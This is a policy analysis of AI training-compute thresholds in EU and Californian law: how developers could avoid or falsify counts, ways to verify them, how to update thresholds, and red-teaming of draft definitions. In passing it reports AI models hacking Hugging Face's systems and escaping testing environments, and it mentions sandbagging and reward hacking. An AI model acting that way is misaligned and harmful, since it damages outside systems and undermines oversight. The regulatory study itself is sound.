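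On a narrow reading, a firm "knows" that its model will pass 10^25 operations only once its managers have approved the compute, so it could delay notification by delaying approval. Suppose a provider budgets 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and privately expects to use another 4 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. If its managers wait until pre-training ends to approve the second budget, the Commission hears months later than it should. The firm could achieve the same result by never adding up the plans of separate teams. The duties would still apply once the model crossed the threshold, but the firm would have a defence against a fine for late notification and would have kept regulators away while it made its main decisions.

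The Commission's reading closes most of this gap, but the guidelines are not binding and the act's wording is narrower. A statute could use "knows or should know" and presume that a developer knows the sum of all the compute it has budgeted or reserved for a model. California relies on a developer's intentions, which is a similar weakness because it gives developers a reason to leave their plans vague.

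*Training Compute Thresholds* identifies six points at which a developer learns more about how much compute its training will use in total. The earliest is infrastructure planning, three to twelve months before training, when estimates are very uncertain. The last is the end of training, when the total is certain but it is too late for precautions. The paper favors the point when the developer commits its chips to the pre-training run. By then the developer has finished its trial runs and can estimate the total with confidence, but has not yet used most of the compute.

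The study then recommends notifying in three stages: a first notice when the developer finalises its compute allocation, a fuller one when training is complete, and another when the model is final. Its summary puts the first notice three to four weeks before training, but its detailed table puts it between a few days and two weeks before. A drafter would do better to tie the first notice to finalising the compute allocation than to a number of weeks.

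The first notice would include the chips planned for each phase, the expected utilisation, and the minimum and maximum length of the run. The maximum length would show whether an optional extension could take the run over the threshold. For example, at 35% utilisation the Californian run would cross 10^26 on its 112th day, so a 100-day run with an optional two-week extension could cross it.

This scheme assumes that training has a clear beginning and end. Vladimir_Nesov, commenting on backslashN's LessWrong post, infers from the companies' published data that OpenAI and Anthropic now continue pre-training existing models. For such continuous training, the Joint Research Centre study suggests starting the duty when a developer commits to a training programme it projects will cross the threshold within a set period.

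### Checking the figure

A developer can evade a compute threshold by reporting too low a total or by not reporting the model at all. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the existing threshold regimes it examines rely on developers' own reports, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them. The possible checks have different legal standing in the EU.

| Check | Legal standing in the EU |
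|---|---|
| Comparing several estimates of the same run | Backed: providers must document compute, training time and energy use, and the Commission can demand information |
| Investigating models that are unusually strong for their declared compute | Partly backed: the Commission can question providers and evaluate models, but no rule sets out this comparison |
| Obtaining records from cloud companies | Proposed: legal authority is unclear |
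| Protecting whistleblowers | Backed: the EU's whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the act |
| Verifying workloads through the chips themselves | Proposed |

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway.

#### Comparing estimates

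A regulator can ask for both the hardware and architecture estimates, and calculate a third from the electricity the run used. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls this highly feasible under the Commission's existing powers. It proposes treating a more than tenfold gap between the estimates as evidence of non-compliance, because honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two. A check this coarse could catch a developer that hid most of a run, but not one that reported 0.90 × 10^26 instead of 1.08 × 10^26.

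The two estimates may also not be independent. Developers commonly calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens their cluster processes each second by the operations each token needs, then dividing by the cluster's peak speed. If they put that figure into the hardware formula, the chip count, time and peak speed cancel, leaving 6 × P × D. The two methods then agree exactly, even if the developer has left tokens out of D. Regulators should therefore require a utilisation figure from another source, such as the chips' own performance counters, although a developer could still falsify every record consistently.

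#### Inferring compute from performance

If a model performs much better than its declared compute suggests, the declared figure is worth checking. The Joint Research Centre study proposes inferring compute from performance to detect figures that are too low and models that developers never declared.

Evidence from 2026 has weakened the case for inferring pre-training compute from capability scores. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, that compare models' pre-training loss (their error in predicting text) with their scores on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly identical loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan attributes this to large-scale reinforcement learning, which he says can greatly improve a model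 without changing its pre-training loss. A regulator relying on capability scores would probably have concluded that o3 used more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, while the loss figures suggest the reverse.

Better algorithms would also produce false alarms. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude models, according to IT之家. For instance, the commenter Vladimir_Nesov had guessed that Claude Opus 4.x took 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit format. After Anthropic's disclosure, he attributed the discrepancy to a mix of 16-bit training, lower utilisation than the estimate had assumed, and about half as much training data per parameter. Willison (2025) includes a note from a writer whom Anthropic had contacted after publication to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model. Surprising performance is a good reason to ask a developer for its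 records, but weak evidence that it lied.

#### Cloud records

Many developers rent their chips, and cloud companies already record who used which hardware and for how long so they can bill for it. A regulator with those records could calculate an upper limit on a run's compute without relying on the developer. But the developer could split the work among several cloud companies, and some developers own their data centres or belong to the same company as their cloud provider. *Training Compute Thresholds* adds that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and suggests that developers could volunteer cloud records as proof of compliance.

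The study discusses finding undeclared runs by making cloud companies identify their large customers, as banks must, and by keeping a register of large clusters. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, included a version of each. Its register would have missed the Californian developer, because it covered only clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, and 30,000 H100s reach about 3 × 10^19. A register meant to support a training threshold has to account for running time, since a smaller cluster can reach the threshold by running for longer.

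#### Whistleblowers

Engineers know which training stages took place, so they can reveal a stage that is missing from every log. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, though the Joint Research Centre study does not settle whether regulators need further measures. It proposes extending protection to employees of cloud companies, who might notice a large run that its developer never declared. Such reporting works better when the law requires itemised reports, because an employee can then point to a specific false or missing entry.

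#### Verification through the chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a developer would prove that it had not trained a model above a threshold. It would provide verified records of every job its data centres ran, without revealing confidential details, and show that the jobs added up to the centres' full capacity, so that none could be missing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests separating model development from other uses of chips by having cloud companies classify their customers' workloads, or by locking some chips into fixed groups that are impractical for training.

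Such proposals depend on the regulator knowing about all of a developer's data centres and having accurate utilisation figures. If the Californian developer's chips ran at 42% utilisation but its records showed 35%, the accounts would still balance, with 1.8 × 10^25 operations of training recorded as idle capacity. Compute accounting could rule this out only if the chips recorded how many operations they performed, in a form the developer could not alter.

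## Choosing the number, adding other triggers and keeping them current

Most American laws with a compute threshold still set it at the 10^26 operations used in President Biden's 2023 executive order, although developers now train their models quite differently.

### Why a fixed number goes out of date

A fixed threshold can become too high or too low, depending on which models lawmakers want it to find.

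If drafters want to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, a fixed threshold becomes too high over time, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations each year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could become unable to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At those rates, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would need the following amounts.

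| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10 times | 1 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a regulator would have to cut the threshold to a ninth of its level every two years to keep covering models of the same ability.

If lawmakers want to cover only the few most advanced models of the day, a fixed threshold will become too low, because leading developers keep using more compute. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Training Compute Thresholds*, training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a threshold that once covered a handful of models soon covers dozens.

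A threshold can also miss part of the frontier itself. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December that most of its 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who revealed the figure, argued in the same remarks, reported by IT之家, that regulators should look beyond the size of a single training run to what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. He expects progress to quicken as AI does more of the work of improving algorithms, even if runs don't get much larger. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had already concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A statute that assumed a constant rate of efficiency gains could therefore go out of date too.

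The kind of compute that matters has also changed. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong, because reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses while answering now matter more. Figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, illustrate the growing importance of reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, but their scores on a capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to IT之家. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares existing threshold laws, finds none that attaches a duty to compute used after training.

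Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI call the general problem governance misspecification. A law relies on a proxy for its purpose, and when the technology changes, complying with the proxy no longer serves that purpose. This can happen even if no firm tries to exploit the law, and deliberate gaming makes it worse. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson's warning that "any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes".

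### Incidents that California's law did not reach

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one public and one unreleased, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to press coverage quoted in a background paper for the California Assembly.

McCandlish's claim that the 10^26 threshold let the incident escape regulation is hard to assess, because he also said Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data.

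SB 53 has a second gap, which changing the compute threshold would not close. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the law sets a high bar for the incidents that developers must report, centred on deaths and injuries, so a break-in that injures nobody can fall short of it. Governor Newsom's September order asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hackings, which implies that the law did not already cover them.

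The agencies answered in November. By then, models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms in dozens of incidents, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state's report recommends wider incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days for critical incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The report also proposes baseline standards for all AI developers and a requirement that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development.

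If the legislature lowered the threshold without widening the list of reportable incidents, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could still go unreported. It could also go unreported if the legislature only widened the list and the model involved fell below the threshold. A drafter therefore has to test the threshold and the list together against a real incident.

### The dispute over 10^25 and 10^26

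The Joint Research Centre study advised the EU in 2025 to raise its threshold tenfold, to 10^26. It argued that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. The study forecast how many models would have passed 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Its estimates ran from 25 to 2,007, so the case for a higher threshold rested on a very uncertain count.

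Anthropic's recommendation of 10^25 for American law goes the other way. The company had called 10^26 a starting point when it backed SB 53.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a 10^25 threshold would burden smaller firms. In October he wrote that an Anthropic-drafted bill circulating in Congress would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he added that 10^25 was about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations he associates with leading models, and that rich laboratories could afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals.

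Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened the comparison with 10^27, because some of its leading models exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. Other developers may well use 10^27, but few of them publish figures.

Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. The Joint Research Centre study estimates that 10^25 operations cost roughly $7 million, which many startups can afford, and that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as many operations each year. At that rate, the same run would cost less than $3 million in three years. A law whose only test is 10^25 operations would indeed reach a growing number of small companies.

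Anthropic's recommendation is for large developers, though, and a size test would exempt startups no matter what they trained. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi describes the company's leaked draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act. With that bill's revenue and spending tests, the remaining dispute is over mid-sized companies and whether inflation and growth will gradually push small firms over a fixed dollar amount.

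The Joint Research Centre's advice also looks weaker in 2026 than it did when the study appeared. The study assumed that training runs would grow faster than efficiency improved. It warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers kept reusing base models and improving them with post-training that used little compute, but said there was no sign of this yet. Kaplan's figures for the three Claude Sonnet models look like an early sign, although reinforcement learning can itself take a lot of compute, so their total training compute may have risen.

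A higher threshold is still safer in Europe than in California, because California has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate models. The study relied on that power when it argued against lowering the number. An American state would do better to combine a threshold of 10^25 with a test of company size. That would cover efficient models like Anthropic's and leave out most of the companies Sacks worries about, but it would also miss a small company with a dangerous model.

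### Requiring both triggers or either one

A law with two triggers can require a project to meet both or treat either as enough. If it requires both, a developer can stay outside the law by avoiding just one trigger, whereas otherwise it has to avoid both.

Casper and colleagues illustrate this with training data. Model-written data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while human-written data is expensive and takes none. A developer can therefore lower either a project's cost or its compute by changing where its data comes from.

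Suppose a law sets thresholds of 10^26 operations and $200 million in development costs, and counts the compute used to generate data. A developer plans to train with 9 × 10^25 operations, which would cost $126 million at the chip price used earlier in this report. It also needs specialist training data, which a model could write with 3 × 10^25 operations for $42 million, or human experts could write for $100 million.

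| Who writes the data | Operations | Cost | If the law requires both | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 1.2 × 10^26 | $168 million | Not covered | Covered |
| Human experts | 9 × 10^25 | $226 million | Not covered | Covered |

Both plans escape a law that applies only to projects over both the compute and cost thresholds. If passing either threshold is enough, neither plan escapes, and mixing the two data sources does not help. To stay within 10^26 operations, the developer could have a model write at most a third of the data, and the project would then cost about $207 million. To get the cost below $200 million, a model would have to write about 45% of the data, which would raise the total to about 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

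The developer could still avoid the rule by shrinking the project. If it cut training by about 3%, to 8.7 × 10^25 operations, and had a model write 40% of the data, it would fall just below both thresholds. To avoid an either-or rule, a developer therefore has to give up some of its model's ability, and how much depends on how tightly legislators set the two numbers.

Casper and colleagues add that two triggers can back each other up in cases of error or fraud. A developer that buys answers from another company's model has an invoice for them, even if it cannot count the operations used to produce them.

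Most laws require several tests to be met at once, mainly to protect small firms. SB 1047 did this, and the current state laws do it for their heaviest duties. California's legislature raised its planned revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

Adding a revenue test is less risky than adding a cost test, because firms are more willing to cut costs than revenue. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* makes this argument in a 2024 essay for Hyperdimensional, the newsletter of Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the case for regulating AI companies instead of models. Companies generally want to grow, so staying below a size threshold works against their interests, whereas compute is an expense they already want to reduce. Few developers would turn away customers to stay below $500 million in revenue.

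Revenue tests can apply too late. The AI Kill Switch Act's test uses the previous year's revenue, so every new system starts outside the law. A developer that replaced its main model every few months and called each one a new system might never be covered. thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, points out that the first day is the most dangerous one, and suggests using expected revenue or company-wide revenue instead.

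Dollar thresholds also loosen as compute gets cheaper. If its price falls by a factor of 1.35 each year, the Kill Switch Act's $100 million compute test will allow about 2.5 times as many operations after three years. Efficiency gains will also have made each operation more useful, so the number allowed should be falling instead. SB 1047 would have made this problem slightly worse by raising its dollar amounts with inflation.

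The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, adds the most measures. It lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million in yearly AI research spending, more than $500 million in AI revenue, more than 500 AI staff, and 10^26 operations or another figure set by a commission. A separate requirement concerns the capabilities of the company's systems. If meeting any one measure were enough for the law to apply, a company would have to keep all six numbers low to avoid it, which no serious competitor could do. But a large firm that barely worked on AI could meet the revenue measure, so the capability requirement would have to exclude it.

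### Alternatives to a fixed number

Legislators and researchers have proposed several ways to make a threshold harder to escape, but most of these would also make it harder for a firm to tell whether it is covered.

| Design | Can a firm predict its coverage? | Can it design around the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption with power to designate (EU AI Act) | Above the threshold, largely; below it, not entirely | Only until the Commission notices the model |
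| Comparison with a reference year's models (SB 1047, May 2024 draft) | Roughly | Not by training efficiently, but possibly by scoring badly on tests |
| Threshold that moves with the largest runs | Poorly | Yes, through what developers choose to disclose |
| Company spending (FRONTIER Act) | Yes | With difficulty |
| Classified capability test (Executive Order 14409) | Not without help from officials | Not by aiming at a number, but possibly by scoring badly |

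**The EU's designation power** lets the Commission cover a model because of its abilities or reach, even if its developer used few operations. A developer therefore gains less from keeping a model just below 10^25 than it would from keeping one just below California's threshold. The power also creates some uncertainty about whether any capable model below 10^25 will be covered. Rebutting the presumption is difficult before training because there is no model to examine, though the Joint Research Centre study suggests that a developer could point to similar existing models.

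**A reference year** ties coverage to what a given amount of compute could achieve in that year. The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls this kind of clause "a bit of a fudge", but a necessary one in a fast-moving industry.

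Under such a clause, a developer that trained more efficiently and matched a 2024 model with a tenth of the compute would still be covered. But few if any models had used 10^26 operations in 2024, so developers would have had to compare their models with a largely hypothetical one. Coverage would also have spread quickly to small companies as they caught up with the best 2024 models, and Sacks's objection would apply more strongly here than to a threshold of 10^25 operations.

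**A moving threshold** would rise as the largest training runs grow. In the Joint Research Centre study's example, it is a tenth of the largest known run, so a run of 5 × 10^26 operations would set it at 5 × 10^25. A laboratory that then revealed a run of 10^27 would raise the threshold to 10^26 and exempt every model between the old and new thresholds, including its own smaller ones. The study recognises that developers might time their disclosures for this reason, and suggests following the trend across many leading models instead of a single run. A moving threshold also makes planning difficult, because a developer's coverage depends on runs that its competitors keep secret. And it rises with spending, so it would miss efficient models.

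Spending thresholds are the easiest for a firm to predict, since it knows its own accounts. Firms can still game them by reclassifying research as engineering or using independent partners, but this is slower and easier to notice than changing a training plan. The dispute over the FRONTIER Act has been about who may change the figures. thezvi quotes an early critic who objected that the regulator could move the thresholds and saw this as a threat to open models. That fear looks misplaced, since the July text would let the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them.

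**Capability tests** come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about, but they have to wait until a developer has trained the model, and scores vary with the wording of the questions. The Joint Research Centre study warns of sandbagging, in which a developer makes a model underperform on purpose, and notes that the model a regulator tests may differ from the one customers use. Using many tests would make sandbagging harder.

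Keeping the test classified, as Executive Order 14409 does, stops a developer from training toward a known score, but the developer must then rely on officials to learn whether it is covered. American developers have already had to rely on officials in this way without a formal test. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House had no specific legal authority and "no concrete thresholds" when it asked Anthropic not to expand access to its Mythos model. Dean Ball called the result an improvised licensing regime. Classification could make sense for the details of a bioweapons test, but developers would still need to know in advance which models they must submit for testing, and they can learn that from a published compute figure.

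OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another proxy, a shared industry limit on pre-training loss. Kaplan replied that developers could easily manipulate the figure and that the limit would restrict GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It might also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan would combine capability tests, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how fast AI speeds up research, resident outside auditors, and a delay before a developer uses a new model to build its successor. The combination would be hard to game, but a company couldn't use any of these measures to determine before training whether the law will apply. They therefore work better as duties for companies already covered than as a way to define which companies are covered.

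### Updating the threshold

Casper and colleagues would require regulators to revise thresholds and counting standards regularly, for example every three or six months. The Joint Research Centre study compares reviews at fixed intervals with constant review by a permanent body. With fixed intervals, a developer can time a run to fall before a change and release information selectively to influence the outcome. A permanent body can react faster, but developers face more surprises and can still choose what to disclose.

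The study's summary recommends reviews twice a year, while its main text leans toward continuous assessment. The study also suggests allowing emergency changes after a breakthrough, and publishing likely future ranges for the threshold because training runs take two to six months. A regulator that lowers the threshold may need a cut-off date so that the law does not suddenly cover years of old models.

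SB 1047 would have let a state agency replace the bill's compute thresholds by regulation. According to the text in AGORA, the original definition would have stayed in place if the agency did nothing by January 2027. That default favours firms that benefit from an outdated number, because they only have to delay the agency to keep it.

SB 53 gives the California Department of Technology less power, since it can only make recommendations. Three of the five criteria for its yearly review (early notice, simplicity and outside verification) favour a simple number such as training compute. The other two require it to consider the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. The department must also align with any federal definition as far as the act's purposes allow. None of the five criteria covers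 whether firms can game the definition or whether dangerous models fall outside it. The state's expert report of June 2025 had recommended that regulators consider risk evaluations and a model's downstream effects as well as its size, as described by Jackson (2025) in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*.

The act does, however, say that "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development. Since some of Anthropic's frontier models took fewer than 10^26 operations, that instruction is now a strong argument for lowering the number or adding another test. The criterion on federal law could favor keeping 10^26 if Congress adopts that number.

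The department stopped taking public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Anthropic's disclosure, and had apparently published no recommendation by early December.

A legislature that doubts its ability to pass regular updates could write them into the law in advance. The threshold might fall by half each year unless the regulator published reasons for choosing another figure. Developers could then predict years ahead whether the law would cover them, and delaying updates would no longer help them. Some would rush to finish runs before each reduction, but a halving would give them much less reason to do so than the tenfold change that both sides are now arguing over. Because a falling threshold reaches smaller companies every year, the law would also need a company-size test.

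### Whether compute should remain the first test

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Transformer defended compute thresholds as only a first filter. Regulators would test every model above the threshold for dangerous abilities and restrict only those that failed. Without a filter, they would have to test thousands of models that plainly posed no danger, at a cost many startups could not afford. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, can be measured only after release.

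Ball's essay argued that a compute threshold would fail whether or not it rose with the frontier. A rising threshold would cover only the largest companies, which already tested their models, and smaller ones would soon reach the same abilities with less compute. A threshold kept at 10^26 would eventually cover much of the industry as compute became cheaper. He preferred existing law, voluntary standards and better testing methods, though he accepted reporting duties at frontier levels of compute. SB 53 consists largely of duties to publish and report, so the two positions are closer on that law than their titles suggest.

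So far, Ball's argument about efficiency has held up better than his prediction about a fixed threshold. By late 2026, the 10^26 threshold was missing some leading models instead of covering most of the industry. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, likewise called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The Joint Research Centre study responds to this criticism by citing the Commission's powers under European law to designate smaller models and to update the number. Current American state laws include neither power.

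Transformer's argument also relied on an observation that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 suggests that this pattern is no longer reliable, at least for pre-training. If a compute threshold selects harmless models, testing will clear them, but a dangerous model that it misses will not be tested. A law that uses compute as a first filter therefore also needs another way to cover models, through a designation power or a test of the company.

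## Red-teaming a draft definition before adoption

A careful reader could have found some of the gaps described so far before any firm relied on them. SB 1047 left the most common kind of modified copy outside both of its categories, and the FRONTIER Act's July text refers to a subsection that does not exist. Other gaps, such as California's omission of synthetic data, are apparent only to someone who knows how developers train models. Red-teaming a draft means asking people with both skills to find ways around it while the drafters can still fix it.

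### How an exercise would run

The drafters begin by stating in a sentence or two which models the rule should cover, so that the attackers can tell a scheme that defeats the rule from one that complies with it. They also give the attackers the full draft with its guidance, and a sample project, such as a planned model with a count of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, a budget and a release date. The attackers then try to produce a model of about the same ability with an official count below 10^26. In one round they may use only lawful schemes, and in another they may falsify records. Keeping the rounds separate shows the drafters whether to change the wording to reduce avoidance or the checks to reduce evasion.

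Engineers know which work can move from one stage of training to another without much loss. Lawyers look for undefined terms and incomplete lists. Former regulators know what an agency notices and how long it takes to act. Employees of the firms the rule would cover know what their company would do, though they have reasons to keep quiet about it.

Each scheme then needs a score, so that the drafters repair the tempting ones first. Suppose that complying with the law would cost the developer $20 million over the model's life. If the regulator defeats the scheme, the developer pays that anyway, plus a $20 million fine. The net gain is the expected saving, minus the expected fine, the extra cost of the scheme and the value of any ability the model loses. With invented figures in millions of dollars:

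| Scheme | Extra cost | Ability lost | Chance of defeat | Net gain | Net gain if the duties cost $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a smaller model | 0 | 60 | 0% | −40 | 140 |
| Move work into a category the law does not count | 3 | 2 | 10% | 11 | 173 |
| Split the work between two companies | 6 | 1 | 30% | 1 | 127 |
| Leave a stage out of the records | 0 | 0 | 60% | −4 | 68 |

When the duties cost little to meet, only the second scheme is clearly worth doing. If the law could delay a release for months and cost the developer $200 million, all four schemes would be profitable, including the fraud. A draft that passes a red-team exercise as a reporting law therefore needs to be red-teamed again if the legislature later adds a power to block models.

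The figures for ability and detection are the hardest to get. Engineers can estimate the lost ability by training small models both ways and comparing them, although the result may not hold at 10^26 operations. Seferis and Fist are fairly optimistic about detection in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, which examines what cloud companies could learn about customers who split or alter their workloads to avoid a rule. If they are right, an attempt to avoid the rule is more likely to be defeated when the developer rents its chips, but not when it owns its data centres.

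The drafters close the loophole behind the highest-scoring scheme, then test the new wording on harmless projects, such as a university's model, a startup's fine-tuning and a safety fix after release. If the new wording covers them, it needs more work. The attackers then try again, because closing one loophole makes others more attractive. If the definition counts the compute used to generate a developer's own synthetic data, the developer has more reason to buy data. If it also counts the compute contractors use to generate data, the developer has more reason to get data from a friendly but unconnected company.

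Comparing the findings of two teams that work separately can also give a rough idea of when to stop. Suppose one team finds 12 schemes and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second team found half of the first team's schemes. If it also found about half of all the schemes, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, since teams of similar people will miss the same schemes.

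### The EU's consultation

The European Union came closest to a public test of a compute definition in 2025. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* set out preliminary rules and invited comments until 22 May, and the final guidelines appeared on 18 July. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) compares the two texts, and several of the changes affect how easily a firm could avoid the rules.

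| Point | Working paper, spring 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 | Likely effect on avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure for calling a model general-purpose | 10^22 operations, as a presumption | 10^23, as an indicative criterion | Less to gain from landing just below the figure, and less certainty |
| Original developer's later training | Could create a separate model above about 3 × 10^24 operations | Always part of the same model | Closes a way of dividing the count |
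| Another firm's modification of a systemic-risk model | Fixed limit of about 3 × 10^24 | A third of the original model's compute | Leaves more room to modify very large models |
| Original and modification together above 10^25 | Modifier responsible if it could know the total | No such condition | Opens a gap between two firms |
| Accuracy of the count | Approximations allowed if they change the result by less than 5% | Estimate within 30% | More room near the threshold |

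The 5% and 30% accuracy figures aren't quite comparable, because the first applied to shortcuts in a calculation and the second applies to the whole estimate. Even so, a developer near 10^25 has more freedom under the final text than under a strict reading of the draft.

The European Commission seems to have raised the first figure so that fewer small developers would carry the duties, and the change had little to do with avoidance. The Commission had based the draft figure of 10^22 on four unnamed models with 1 billion to 3.8 billion parameters, which took between 3 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 operations to train. Three of the four were above the draft figure, and only one is above the final figure.

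The consultation therefore closed one gap but opened another, because the dropped condition had covered two firms that cross 10^25 only when their compute is added together. An industry submission had objected that a cumulative count could catch small companies for slight modifications, as the condition would have done. It is unclear whether the submission caused the change. The objection was reasonable, but the Commission could have met it by exempting small modifications instead of dropping the condition. A second consultation round on the revised text would have given respondents a chance to point this out.

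The Commission's Joint Research Centre also supplied scientific evidence for the guidelines. Four outside experts wrote the centre's study of compute thresholds, which covers several ways to game a compute count. The Commission's rules on combined models and synthetic data are stricter than those the experts recommended.

A consultation differs from a red-team exercise mainly in that it asks people for their views, not for ways around the draft definition. The European Commission sought views particularly from industry, civil society, academics and public authorities. Commenters wrote mostly about how the rules would affect them, and a firm that had noticed a gap it could exploit had no reason to mention it.

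### A treaty definition and a compute ledger

Researchers have run more deliberate attacks on their own proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, drafted an international agreement to halt superintelligent AI development. It would require owners to register any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. To stop owners from dividing a cluster on paper, the definition treated chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, if the connections between machines exceeded 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they were networked to work together. They chose 25 gigabits because it is slower than the links inside AI data centres but faster than almost any ordinary internet connection.

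One of their colleagues then attacked the definition, as described in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), by pointing out that a developer could spread a training run across thousands of small, unregistered sites. The definition already prohibited this, because the chips would be working together. But the prohibition would be hard to enforce, because an inspector who found one site would see only a small cluster whose owner denied any wrongdoing.

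The colleague reviewed research on distributed training and built a simulator to estimate how good a model such a network could produce, extrapolating from published experiments to untested sizes. The repair added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A limit on speed alone presumably let an evader fill a site with slow chips that had plenty of memory. MIRI estimates that the new limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces an evader to use five times as many sites.

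The post's claim that the change closes the loophole is too strong, because a government that wanted a secret model badly enough would pay double. The number of sites probably matters more, because each site needs equipment and visits from technicians, any of which could expose the operation. If each site had one chance in 10,000 of exposing the network, 4,000 sites would carry a 33% risk of exposure and 20,000 sites an 86% risk. Those odds are invented, but they illustrate why changing a definition may be worthwhile even if it only makes a scheme easier to detect.

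American officials took longer to address memory. They restricted memory bandwidth in 2025, after Nvidia had designed chips around two successive versions of the export rules. MIRI found the memory problem in its draft agreement before any state had adopted it, and finding and fixing it took some research and a change to one sentence.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published an attack on their own method along with the method itself. Their proposal, dated 17 November, is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, not to decide which models a law covers, but it relies on the same kind of records. Each company would:

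- log all its computing in chip-hours, recording for each job who ran it, on which chips, and with what code or data;
- classify each job according to whether it helps to make AI more capable, using AI classifiers and human reviewers;
- publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, for a third-party auditor to verify.

In their example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its compute to make models more capable, while one that is slowing down uses 20%.

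Dean and Larsen argue that this baseline is "not sufficiently robust" because verifying a real slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They describe at least seven attacks. Two of these, using someone else's computing and classifying capability work as something harmless, worry Dean and Larsen partly because a company could drift into either without telling an outright lie. They therefore want each report to state explicitly that the company is doing neither. They also want companies to publish through a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures, since an executive who must sign the figures will probably check them.

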